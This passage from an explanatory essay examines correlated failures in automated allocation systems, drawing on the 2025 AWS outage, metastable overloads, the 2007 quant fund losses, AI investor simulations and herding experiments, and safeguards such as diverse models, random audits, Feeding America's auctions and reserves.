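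4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the one in use.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time the record became empty. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand. They identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the record by 2:25 a.m.

The AWS outage fits Perrow's theory better than the Ohio blackout does. Each process did what its designers intended, and the accident came from the timing between them. The accident could only happen with two Enactors running, so the redundancy AWS had added for safety made it possible, as Sagan would have expected. That doesn't show the redundancy was a mistake, since nobody knows how many outages it had prevented.

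The DynamoDB failure that triggered the outage ended at 2:25 a.m., but about four-fifths of the outage was still to come. AWS keeps track of its physical servers through leases, short-term registrations that a management system renews every few minutes. A server without a lease can't take on new work. Renewal needs DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for two and a half hours. When DynamoDB recovered, the management system tried to renew them all at once. There were so many that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue, which AWS calls "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming requests and began restarting the management machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 all the leases were back.

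The backlog then spread to the system that connects new servers to the network. That system had hours of changes to catch up on, so servers started without a working connection. Automated health checks tested them too early, marked healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This repeated switching overloaded the health checks and triggered an automatic transfer that removed more capacity. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic transfer.

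Many services failed together because they relied on one database and one record. Servers that were already running were unaffected, and customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies. Other fallbacks were affected by the same fault. Some customers around the world couldn't query their data because the software looked up their user groups in Virginia. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because its designers had prepared for the account system to stop responding, but not for it to return incorrect responses.

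AWS then switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct them. The Pragmatic Engineer notes that the company's summary does not explain why recovery took so long. The Register, a technology news site, blamed the departure of experienced staff. That would be a case of the lost skills Bainbridge described, but AWS's account neither confirms nor rules out the claim.

### Overload that outlasts its trigger

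*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern. In a metastable failure, a temporary shock overloads a system, and the overload sustains itself after the shock ends. AWS's account of the lease problem closely matches this definition, though it doesn't use the term.

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and customers send 80. Each customer waits a few seconds for an answer and, if none comes, tries again, making up to three attempts in total. A short fault causes a queue to build up, so every customer waits too long and retries. The server now receives 240 requests a second and spends its time on requests that customers have already stopped waiting for, so the overload continues even after the original fault is fixed.

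| Customers' requests per second | Load in normal operation | Load once everyone retries | After a temporary fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 90 | Recovers without help |
| 80 | 80 | 240 | Stays overloaded |
| 120 | 120 | 360 | Was overloaded already |

If a server has capacity C, customers send L requests and retries multiply the load by m, the system is safe when L is below C/m. It is vulnerable when L is between C/m and C, because it works normally only until something disturbs it. Operators then have to cut customers' requests below C/m to rescue it. For example, if capacity is 100, customers send 80 requests and retries triple the load, operators have to cut requests from 80 to below 33. AWS engineers did something similar when they limited requests and emptied the queues.

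Food orders can behave in the same way. If shops that receive half of what they ordered ask for double next time, orders stay too high after the mill has reopened, and head office can no longer tell how much each shop needs. Forced selling in financial markets can create a similar loop.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. These failures included at least four of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers' errors and hidden bugs started about 45% of them, and more than 55% ended only after operators reduced the load directly. The reports were often vague, so classifying the failures took judgement. Companies also publish reports mostly on their worst incidents, so the study shows that metastable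 failures are common among severe outages but not how common they are overall.

Companies accept the risk because running in the vulnerable range is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache (a fast store of recent answers) handles 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. An allocator chosen for its efficiency in normal weeks will tend to run in this range.

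Brooker (2021) thinks Bronson and colleagues overstated the novelty of the idea, because specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. Their experience makes the pattern more credible outside computing. Prediction is still at an early stage. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simple model for finding out whether a system has metastable states, and *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulations to estimate when a service becomes vulnerable.

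### How much time people had

| | North America, 2003 | Iberia, 2025 | AWS, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A line touched a tree | A generator's transformer disconnected | A delayed process applied an old plan |
| Common cause | Uncut trees, then relays that misread overload | Weak voltage control and unsuitable protection settings | Many services relying on one record |
| Path of spread | Power moved to the remaining lines | Each disconnection raised the voltage | Backlogs passed from system to system |
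| Time between trigger and collapse | One hour | Under half a minute | None |
| Means of recovery | Restoring power area by area, over days | Restarting with hydro plants and neighbours' power | Manual repair, then limiting requests and restarting machines |

In these cases, the relays, the generators' protection and the Enactors followed rules that engineers had written, and no AI model made a bad forecast or chose a bad allocation. The cases therefore provide no evidence of how often an AI allocator would be wrong, but they do show how far a small fault can spread when automated systems allocate power or computing capacity with little slack. A more intelligent allocator would not remove that danger unless it also had time and room to act.

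*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides a working control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. FirstEnergy lost sensing, so it had no reason to attempt the other two, although it had an hour to act. Spanish operators could see the voltage and had reactors that would have lowered it, but couldn't switch them on quickly enough. An AI system could plausibly have helped in both cases, by noticing that FirstEnergy's alarms had gone silent and by switching on the Spanish reactors within a second. But it would also have added another fast automatic component that could fail in its own ways.

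### When more central control is part of the remedy

The 2003 blackout suggests that decentralisation is not always safer, because nobody was in charge of the whole system. FirstEnergy, the neighbouring utility American Electric Power, and the coordinators MISO and PJM each saw part of the problem. MISO was supposed to oversee FirstEnergy but had no signed agreement giving it authority to do so, and it was using out-of-date data on some lines. MISO and PJM had no joint procedure for trouble near their common border. The four organisations also disagreed about how much power the Sammis–Star line could carry. FirstEnergy had rated it at 1,310 megavolt-amperes, while the other three used 950 for normal operation and 1,076 for emergencies.

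At 15:35 American Electric Power saw that a line it shared with FirstEnergy was overloaded and asked PJM to arrange 350 MW of relief by cutting electricity trades. Neither American Electric Power nor PJM knew that another major line had failed three minutes earlier. Cutting trades would have done little anyway, because most of the power on the shared line was going to customers around Cleveland, and only FirstEnergy could disconnect them. The shared line failed while the two companies were still discussing the request.

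Industry rules on reliability were voluntary, and many were vague. The Task Force recommended mandatory standards with penalties in both countries and a stronger central body to oversee them, according to its press release, quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Final Blackout Report Released Today*. Authority over the grid was loose and local even though the grid was tightly coupled across half a continent, which is another instance of Perrow's dilemma.

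The Task Force mostly wanted to centralise information and rules, though. A coordinator can monitor every line and order a utility to act in an emergency without running every power station on ordinary days. Central monitoring is also a single point of failure. MISO's job was to monitor the wider grid, but it lost much of that view for the afternoon because one analyst forgot a setting.

In Spain, the expert panel wants closer coordination between grid operators and generators, but it also wants generators to adjust their reactive power automatically as the voltage at their own connection changes. A power station that does this responds to local conditions without central instructions, much as Hayek's buyers of tin respond to a price. It reacts in a fraction of a second, even when the control room is too slow. Someone at the centre must still set the right rule, because a bad rule copied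 to every generator in the country would be a new common cause of failure.

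## When investors and banks rely on similar models

In a market economy, thousands of funds, banks and private investors decide separately which companies get money and on what terms. But many of them use the same prices and company accounts, build similar models and rent technology from the same suppliers. Finance is the best-studied case of such shared-model allocation, and it has had a sudden correlated failure among computer-driven funds that had different owners and knew little about one another's holdings.

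### August 2007

The funds were quantitative, meaning computer models chose their shares, and most were market-neutral. A market-neutral fund buys shares it expects to do well and shorts an equal value of others, meaning it sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. If the whole market falls, the fund's losses on the shares it bought and its gains on the shares it shorted should roughly cancel.

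In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful of these funds had losses unprecedented in their history. Newspapers reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month to date. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a normal distribution, even one such day would be practically impossible, so the risk models were almost certainly wrong.

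Because funds keep their trades secret, Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, reconstructed the week using a simple test strategy in place of the funds' real trades. Each day the strategy bought American shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better, with each position sized in proportion to the share's difference from the average. This strategy makes money when prices overshoot and then move back.

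| August 2007 | Test strategy | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +0.04% |

From Tuesday to Thursday the strategy lost 6.85%, or 7.6 standard deviations based on its 2006 returns. Over the whole week it lost only 0.43%.

Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund or a bank's trading desk had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. It sold the shares it owned and bought back those it had sold short. These trades moved prices against every fund with similar positions but hardly affected the market as a whole, because the sales and purchases roughly balanced. Some of the other funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further.

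Borrowing made this loop stronger. The test strategy's average return, before trading costs, had shrunk from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 as more money competed for the same opportunities, and funds borrowed more to keep up their investors' returns. Suppose a fund has 100 of its own money and holds shares worth 800, and its lender allows it to hold no more than eight times its own money. If the shares fall by 1%, the fund has 92 left and may hold only 736. Its shares are worth 792, so it has to sell 56, or 7% of its original holding. If all similar funds do the same and push the price down by another 0.7%, they have to sell again. When each fall causes a further fall r times as large, the total is roughly the first fall multiplied by

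1/(1 − r).

With r at 0.7, an initial fall of 1% grows to 3.3% in total. If lenders let the fund hold only three times its own money, the same initial fall would force it to sell 2% of its holding, r would be 0.2, and the total fall would be 1.25%.

The companies had not changed, so once the forced selling stopped, prices moved most of the way back. Funds that had cut their positions missed part of the recovery. A fund that followed the test strategy but halved its positions on Thursday evening would have ended the four days down 3.9% instead of 0.9%.

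Khandani and Lo's second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008), used records of individual trades to date the selling more precisely. They found signs that it had begun in July. Selling surged on 1 August between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and for longer on 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. From 8 August, market-makers, firms that stand ready to trade with anyone who wants to buy or sell, seem to have reduced the money they put at risk, leaving the market less able to absorb trades when this capacity was most needed.

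The evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo call their account speculative. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry knew what had happened, but a year later they suspected that even those people had not been fully aware of the wider situation. A fund's managers could see its losses but not how many others held the same shares. Khandani and Lo quote an analyst, Rothman, who thought the risk models had not accounted for quantitative managers "becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion".

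The funds lost money together because they held similar positions, not necessarily because their forecasts were wrong. Khandani and Lo doubt that any particular algorithm broke down, and the quick rebound supports their view. In the same way, 200 shops could overload the best mill in the region by all correctly choosing it. A check that compares only the models' errors would miss this danger.

The direct damage to allocation was probably small, since few companies change their plans because of one week's share prices. The case also predates modern AI, so it shows what can happen when portfolios are alike, but not whether AI makes them more alike.

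### Simulated investors and the hot stove

Runs on investment funds are easier to study in a simulation. Investors in a mutual fund can redeem their shares for cash. If many redeem at once, the fund may have to sell assets at poor prices, leaving less for those who stay. Each investor therefore has to consider both the fund's condition and what the others will do.

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of AI on this decision. Q-learning programs learn by trial and error, while language models reason from a written description of the situation. The Q-learning investors all redeemed, even when the fund was so sound that they had no reason to. The language models never redeemed from a sound fund, but their choices were unpredictable when the fund's condition was middling.

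A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of what each action pays. In its simplest form, it corrects the estimate after every attempt:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (payoff − old estimate),

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly it learns. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 nine times out of ten and nothing when the fund defaults. Staying pays 1.35 on average, so it is the better choice. An investor that has seen only good rounds values staying at 1.5. If a is 0.5, a single default cuts this to 0.75, less than the value of redeeming. The investor now redeems, and because it no longer stays, it doesn't see the good rounds that would correct its estimate.

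This is the hot stove effect, named after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. The bank that refused everyone from one town had the same problem. Q-learning programs occasionally try the other action, but another default can undo what they learn from it. If enough other investors leave, staying may in fact become the worse choice. The Q-learning investors all ended up worse off by learning to act together, whereas researchers have found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high together and all benefit.

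The language models had a different problem in that copies of the same model, given the same instructions, formed different beliefs about what the others would do and acted differently. This happened when a fund was in middling condition, where economic theory allows either everybody to stay or everybody to redeem, and the instructions favoured neither. Using one model everywhere therefore does not guarantee identical decisions, at least where the evidence leaves the answer open.

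Anand and colleagues then gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund. This gave each model a reason to prefer one outcome, so their beliefs became more alike and they took the same action. Acting alike makes the models more predictable, but it makes the fund safer only if they all stay invested. The same information had no effect on the Q-learning investors.

The experiment cannot show how often real funds would face such runs, because it used one simplified game and real trading firms can limit or override their programs. It is also unclear how much trading works this way. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that trading based on machine learning makes up 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets, but other researchers give almost the same range for algorithms of every kind, including simple fixed rules.

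### Less copying than among people

Investors herd when they follow the crowd instead of their own information. Suppose several people each get a private hint about whether to buy or sell a share. Each hint is right 70% of the time, and they decide in turn. If the first two buy, a third person who gets a hint to sell has good reason to think they know better. If she buys too, the fourth person learns nothing new from her decision, and everyone afterwards may buy for the same reason. Economists call this an information cascade. The first two hints will both be wrong 9% of the time, and everyone can then end up making the wrong choice.

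In a market with flexible prices, copying earlier buyers usually gains little because the price already reflects what they knew. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, repeated classic herding experiments with language models instead of people. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports the figures for one experiment whose original participants were financial professionals. The AI agents followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades appeared in 0% to 9% of the agents' decisions and roughly 20% of the professionals'.

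In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee conclude that AI-powered advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. They also find that the agents had some human biases, and that they herded when it was profitable and their instructions explicitly told them to maximise profit. In a discussion of the paper, Haoyang Liu credits Hansen and Lee with recognising that the effect could go either way.

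Investors can also move together without herding. The agents in such an experiment don't copy one another much, but the experimenter gives each of them separate information. Measured agreement between language models suggests that real investors who ask similar models to read the same company report may all get the same wrong answer. They would then all sell without looking at what the others were doing. Relying on their own information would not protect them, because it would come from similar models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* adds that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress.

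Results from other simulated markets are less reassuring. *Machine Spirits* (2026) ran six agents through fifty rounds of a standard asset-pricing experiment and found that different language models behaved very differently. It suggests that earlier simulated markets may have been calmer because their agents lacked variety. If so, mixing models would make their errors less alike but would not necessarily steady prices, because the agents also react to one another.

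*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders show many of the patterns behavioural economists have documented in people, but act more consistently on their stated expectations. It also found that instructions based on behavioural finance could change how the agents traded and stabilise the market. Being able to influence agents this way is useful, but it also means that the default instructions in a popular trading product could become a shared cause of failure.

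### A market that tips into monoculture

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model investors whose AI systems do share errors (this is a different Meng from the one in the famine study). Let φ be the share of investors who use AI, and ρ the extent to which their systems' errors are shared. A third quantity, β, measures how strongly a wrong price changes an asset's real value. A company whose share price falls may have to pay more for loans, for example, and is then really worth less. AI systems retrained on the new data may rate it lower still, and their users sell more. The strength of this loop is

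r = φρβ/λ′,

where λ′ is the price impact, or how far an order of a given size moves the price. As with forced selling, the loop multiplies the original shock by 1/(1 − r). Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. A loss of 10% would become one of 11.8% to 15.4%.

If β is zero, so is r. Shared errors then make prices more volatile, but losses don't cause further losses. When they do, the model predicts calmer ordinary days and worse extreme ones, similar to the pattern in the 100 districts with a single allocator.

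In a deep market, large orders hardly move the price. Meng and Chen claim that AI adoption reduces market depth, and that this makes risk grow faster than adoption. But in their equations, adoption makes the market deeper. Price impact, which they define as the inverse of depth, falls as AI spreads because market-makers can partly predict orders that resemble one another. Their formula divides risk, r, by price impact, λ′, so r rises faster as λ′ falls. However, a feedback loop that works through prices should weaken when orders move prices less. The claim that risk accelerates is therefore doubtful, though it remains plausible that more users, more similar errors and stronger feedback each increase the danger.

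The tipping argument holds whatever the market's depth. A fund manager who loses money by being different may be dismissed, but one who loses it along with everybody else has an excuse, so AI becomes more attractive to each manager as others adopt it. Suppose that out of 100 managers, 20 use AI whatever the others do, 70 will switch once at least 25 managers use it, and 10 never will. The number of users stays at 20. If a small rise in career pressure then leads five of the 70 to switch without waiting, there are 25 users, so the other 65 switch too and the total rises to 90.

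If the pressure then returns to its old level, nobody switches back, because far more than 25 managers still use AI. Meng and Chen claim to prove that, in models of this type, the change is hard to reverse only if people lose their skills. The example suggests that this claim is too strong, because the change is hard to reverse even when nobody loses any skills. Losing them would make it harder still. In Meng and Chen's simulation of 500 institutions, adoption rose from 10% to about 40% and stopped well short of a monoculture.

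### What the fund data can show

Managers of large portfolios in the United States report many of their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter on Form 13F. Meng and Chen collected 99.5 million entries from the forms that 10,957 managers filed for 2013 to 2024. Their main comparison covers managers with at least $500 million, up to the end of 2022. They scored each pair of portfolios from 0, for no holdings in common, to 1, for the same holdings in the same proportions. The average score was 0.089 up to September 2016 and 0.100 afterwards. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings grew from 38% to 52%.

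These increases are statistically significant, but the forms don't record who uses AI. Meng and Chen chose late 2016 as the dividing line because asset managers began using deep learning around then. Index funds also grew during these years, and a few technology companies became a much larger part of the stock market. If two managers own Apple shares and the price doubles, their portfolios will usually become more alike even if neither trades.

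The 18–54% range depends on three estimates that are also indirect:

| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of investors using AI (φ) | 0.70 | The trend towards similar portfolios |
| Shared error (ρ) | 0.60 | Returns varied 36% less between AI-using managers than between others |
| Feedback from prices to real values (β) | 0.28 | How long prices stay away from estimated values |

The first estimate uses the similarity of portfolios to measure AI use, although AI use is supposed to explain that similarity. The second treats the whole difference in returns as shared AI error, but managers who prefer the same industries would produce the same pattern. Meng and Chen acknowledge that the third can't distinguish between feedback and investors sensibly taking time to learn. The three estimates multiply to about 0.12, so the result also depends heavily on λ′. Meng and Chen's range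 for r requires λ′ to be between about 0.34 and 0.78. If λ′ were 1, extreme losses would be 13% larger.

To isolate the effect of AI, Meng and Chen use an instrumental variable, a quantity that should be related to AI adoption but should affect the similarity of portfolios only through that adoption. They take the share of a manager's 2013–15 portfolio that was in the 50 most widely held securities, and multiply it by the average similarity of all the other managers' portfolios in each quarter. Neither part measures AI, and when portfolios are converging generally, a manager who already favoured widely held securities may come to resemble the others for many reasons. A second version replaces the average similarity with the data-centre revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, adjusted for market conditions. That revenue is more closely related to AI, but it is a single series for the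 whole market, so anything else that rose at the same time could produce the same result.

Meng and Chen tried to rule out other explanations. The relationship also appears among managers who hold no index-tracking investments, and it weakens greatly when growth in the use of words such as "blockchain" and "cloud" replaces the trend. They also found that the returns of AI-using managers differed from one another about as much in turbulent quarters as in calm ones, while other managers' returns spread further apart. Their model predicts this because shared errors are always present. But there were few turbulent quarters, and finding no significant change is weak evidence that nothing changed.

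The paper also describes price movements within single days, such as 5 August 2024, when Japan's Nikkei index fell by 12.4%. These details come from the model, so they can't confirm it. Meng and Chen call their causal evidence suggestive, which is fair for the modest convergence of portfolios but would be generous for the 18–54% amplification, because nobody has observed extra losses of that size and traced them to AI.

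### Shared suppliers and predicted herding

Central banks warn about shared suppliers and herding, but they have much better evidence about shared suppliers, because supervisors can find out which companies provide a bank's models and computing capacity. The claim that AI will make banks and funds herd, by buying, selling or refusing loans together, is mostly a prediction.

The earlier warnings covered both herding and concentration. In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, an article for the European Central Bank (ECB), Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) said that widespread AI use and concentrated suppliers could increase operational risk, and that AI might also lead to more herding. In February 2025 Michael Barr, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's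 *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). Hansen and Lee's experiments later that year gave some evidence against his warning about herding.

According to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Accelerate the Next Financial Crisis, Bank of England Warns*, the Bank's July 2026 assessment concentrates on suppliers and infrastructure. Banks increasingly depend on a few cloud companies and AI developers, so an outage or cyberattack at one of them could disrupt many banks at once. The Bank of England thinks AI could make disruption spread faster, but does not predict that it will cause the next crisis.

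An ECB paper reached a similar conclusion in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). It found that financial institutions can face a common risk even when they use AI for different tasks. If one bank uses a supplier's model to score borrowers and another uses it to detect fraud, an outage stops both. Banks are also exposed through the companies they lend to, which may rely on the same suppliers. About 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, up by about 6.5 percentage points in a year, but this figure doesn't measure how similar their AI-based decisions are.

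In December 2025, advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, took a broader look at how the properties of AI could interact with known sources of systemic risk (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025). They say the rapid spread of AI justifies the work, even though its effects on the economy are uncertain. Their paper analyses possible risks and does not report a new observation of herding.

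The two risks also call for different evidence and remedies. An outage is visible because a bank's systems stop, and a second supplier on separate infrastructure would help even if its model made exactly the same mistakes. If models herd or share errors, the systems keep working and separate infrastructure doesn't help, because the problem is in their decisions. A list of suppliers can't show whether the banks' credit models would all tighten lending in the same month.

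The ECB paper recommends collecting better data on AI use. If researchers had a record of which institutions use which models for which decisions, they could compare institutions that use the same model with other institutions during a week of market stress. Meng and Chen had to infer AI use from portfolios and company filings because they had no such record.

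## Safeguards and what they cost

Suppose a regulator's records showed that most banks used the same model to approve loans. Making some of them switch would force well-run banks to use a model they think is worse. Most safeguards against correlated failure similarly burden someone in ordinary weeks to make a rare bad week less harmful. Most also address only one part of the failure. For example, a second forecast can help reveal that the first was bad, while a reserve of flour can make up for what wasn't ordered because of it.

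### The regulator's dilemma

In 2011 Nicholas Beale and colleagues described a conflict between the safety of each bank and the safety of the banking system. In their model, banks divide their money among several risky assets, and a bank fails if it loses more than it can absorb. Spreading money over more assets makes any one bank safer. But if all banks spread their money in the same way, they fail together, and many failures at once harm an economy much more than isolated ones.

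Suppose two banks each invest 100, and each fails if it loses more than 40. In any year, each asset has a 90% chance of losing nothing, an 8% chance of losing 60% of its value and a 2% chance of losing everything, independently of the others. A bank with all its money in one asset fails whenever that asset loses anything. A bank that splits its money equally between two assets survives a 60% loss on one of them, because it loses only 30.

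| Arrangement | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds one asset, different from the other's | 10% | 1% |
| Both banks split their money between the same two assets | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Each bank splits its money between two assets of its own | 4.6% | 0.2% |

With only two assets available, both banks would choose the second arrangement, and a supervisor who examined them one at a time would approve. But if a joint failure does more than five times as much harm as a single one, the first arrangement has the lower expected harm. The regulator then has to decide whether to let each bank make itself as safe as it can or require the banks to differ somewhat.

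The third arrangement avoids the dilemma, but it needs four independent assets instead of two. For AI allocators, an independent asset would be a model with its own errors, and the measured overlap between frontier models suggests there are few of these. A regulator who told every lender to use the best available ensemble would be choosing the arrangement in the second row, where each lender makes fewer mistakes but all lenders make the same ones.

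Requiring banks to differ from one another also creates a political problem. If a bank fails because the regulator kept it from copying its safer neighbours, its customers will blame the regulator, but nobody will notice a joint failure that the requirement prevented.

### Paying for different errors

Buying forecasts from two companies isn't enough to prevent shared errors if both use the same sales file. A buyer can also vary the data, such as by basing one forecast on sales and another on counts of empty shelves. Another option is to vary the objective, as researchers did in the American hospital study when they predicted illness instead of cost.

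The buyer then has to measure whether the errors differ. It can run both systems on past cases with known answers and count the cases that both get wrong. If each system is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 cases should produce two or three joint errors if the errors are independent, and about 22 if they have a correlation of 0.42, the figure found for frontier judges from different providers. That difference is easy to see, but a correlation of 0.07 would produce about six joint errors, which is hard to distinguish from independence without several thousand cases. Most past cases come from ordinary weeks, so the test should also include disruptions such as closed bridges, invented if necessary. The buyer has to repeat the test after major updates, because a supplier may start building on its competitor's model.

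The buyer pays for the second system and for people to settle disagreements between the two. At a correlation of 0.42, the systems would disagree on at least 5.5% of cases. When only one system is wrong, it is equally likely to be either one, so always trusting the second would not reduce errors.

### How many refusals to check

If a rule wrongly refuses a share e of the people it turns down, the chance that n random checks find no mistake is

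(1 − e)^n.

With e at 5%, this drops below 5% at 59 checks. Other aims need more checks:

| Aim, if 5% of refusals are wrong | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of finding at least one mistake | 59 |
| The same, if the checker recognises only half the mistakes | 119 |
| A 90% chance of showing that the rate is above an acceptable 2% | About 300 |
| An estimate accurate to within 2 percentage points | About 460 |

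The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many people the rule has refused, as long as the refusals far outnumber the checks. A few hundred visits to randomly chosen families would have given Telangana a usable estimate for all 1.86 million cancelled cards. Centralisation also reduces the checking required, because one national rule needs 59 checks, while 100 separate district rules need 59 each, or 5,900 in total.

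A national sample can still miss a mistake that is concentrated in a small group. If the group makes up 2% of refusals and 5% of its refusals are wrong, 59 national checks will include about one of its members. Reaching 59 members would take roughly 2,950 random checks, or a separate sample of the group if someone already suspects a problem. Officials in Telangana often sided with the system (second row of the table), which is a reason to hide the algorithm's verdict from the people doing the checks.

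Checking works when the fact in question can be established now, such as whether a family owns a car. To learn whether refused borrowers would have repaid, a bank has to lend to some of them, chosen at random. The bank in the earlier example refused 400 applicants, of whom either 40 or 350 would have repaid. The bank could tell which from 20 random loans, since about two would be repaid in the first case and 17 or 18 in the second. The test costs more in the first case, where the bank makes about 18 bad loans and learns that its model was mostly right.

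### The fairness objection

If a transplant service gives a liver at random to a patient with a low score, somebody with a higher score doesn't get it and may die. Even when the stakes are lower, two families in the same position can get different answers without having agreed to take part in an experiment, and the family that loses the draw may reasonably ask why.

The objection is much weaker for checks, which use some public money but take nothing else from other applicants. It is also fairly weak for random service when the supply can grow, as with food cards. When the supply is fixed, the allocator can limit the lottery to people close to the cut-off, whose scores differ by less than the likely error in the scores. Their ranking is nearly arbitrary, so a lottery does little harm and arguably treats them more fairly.

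A lottery near the cut-off tests only the decisions made there. It would have missed the young liver patients whom the score placed far down the list. Giving everyone a small chance would test the whole range, but this is hard to justify when the resource is a liver. Transplant services are probably better off having independent doctors review implausible scores, even though this is slower and gives weaker evidence.

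### Feeding America's auctions

An allocator can also make up for missing information by leaving part of the decision to people who have it. Feeding America, a non-profit that distributes about 300 million pounds of donated food a year to 210 regional food banks, did this in 2005. Prendergast (2017), who helped design the change, describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*.

Until 2005, Feeding America used a queue to allocate food to food banks. It compared the food each one had received with a measure of local poverty called the Goal Factor, and offered the next truckload to the food bank at the front, which had four to six hours to reply. The queue almost exactly met its target of distributing pounds of food in proportion to need, since a food bank with 1% more need received 1.01% more pounds. But pounds were only a proxy for what a food bank could use. Food banks got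 about three-quarters of their food from other donors, and Feeding America knew little about it. It offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank when the warehouse there was already full of them. A food bank that refused a load lost its place in the queue as if it had accepted.

Since 2005, Feeding America has given each food bank a budget in an internal currency called shares, which can be spent only on food from the system. Food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads twice each weekday, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. Every night, Feeding America returns the spent shares to all the food banks in proportion to need. If they spent 10,000 shares that day, a food bank with 2% of the total need gets 200. A food bank in a rich area can't buy more by raising more money. A food bank also no longer gains by exaggerating its needs, because bidding too much for cereal leaves it with less for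 everything else. Bids can be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by collecting a load that nobody wants.

Prendergast analysed 64,570 auctions up to the end of 2011. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks with little food from other sources tended to buy large amounts of the cheaper kinds. Compared with the equal mix they would have had under the queue, they received 66% more cheap food and 10% more expensive food. Better-supplied banks received less of both, partly because they left shares unspent. Total supply rose by more than 50 million pounds of food in the first year. Food banks also began auctioning their own surplus, about 12 million pounds a year.

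The new system looks much worse by the old target. A quarter of food banks get less than half as many pounds for their level of need as before, while another quarter get about twice as many. An auditor who still counted pounds would probably have recommended returning to the queue.

There was no control group, so the auctions may not explain all of the growth in supply, and bids show what food-bank managers wanted, not whether their clients ate better. The designers had worried about small food banks, so they offered them credit and set up a committee to hear appeals. Small banks used credit in about 11% of all winning bids from 2008, which is good evidence that they were taking part. Prendergast also finds it reassuring that nobody ever appealed to the committee, but a lack of appeals is weaker evidence, as wrongly cancelled food cards show.

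Designing the system took a committee more than a year, and food banks now have to spend time bidding. According to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025), the auctions still take place twice a day. Auctions suit food distribution because more than a million pounds of food arrive daily, so a food bank that loses one auction can bid again soon, whereas a patient waiting for a liver may not have time to wait for another. The system is still partly centralised because one formula sets every budget, and a mistake in the Goal Factor would affect all 210 food banks.

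### Reserves, drills and second providers

A reserve helps whatever the cause of a shortage. Its size depends on how quickly the allocator finds and corrects its mistakes:

days of stock needed = share of supply missing × days until supply recovers.

If flour deliveries are a fifth too low, the region needs two days' supply in storage to cover a ten-day recovery, or 12 days' supply to cover a 60-day one. An allocator that checks its results can shorten the recovery and so reduce spending on warehouses.

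A shared reserve is cheaper than separate ones, but it works only if districts fail independently. In the example with 100 districts, each failing in 5% of seasons, a shared reserve large enough to cover ten districts is sufficient in about 99% of seasons with independent failures. If one allocator serves all 100, the same reserve covers only a tenth of the need whenever that allocator fails.

Regulators require banks to hold capital, which absorbs losses, and liquid assets, which banks can quickly turn into cash. Cecchetti and colleagues think the most pressing task for financial regulators is to recalculate both requirements for the speed and scale of AI. Borrowers may pay part of the cost of any increase through more expensive loans.

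In a drill, people use the fallback while the main allocator still works. In the earlier decay model, a fallback that loses 20% of its capacity a year has an average of 17% left when the main allocator fails, if failures come every 20 years. A yearly drill that fully restored the fallback would keep it at 80%. If each failure lasted a year, the drill would save an average of about 12 days' supply a year. If each lasted a week, it would save only about a fifth of a day's supply a year, and a drill that left shelves half empty for a day would lose more supply than it saved.

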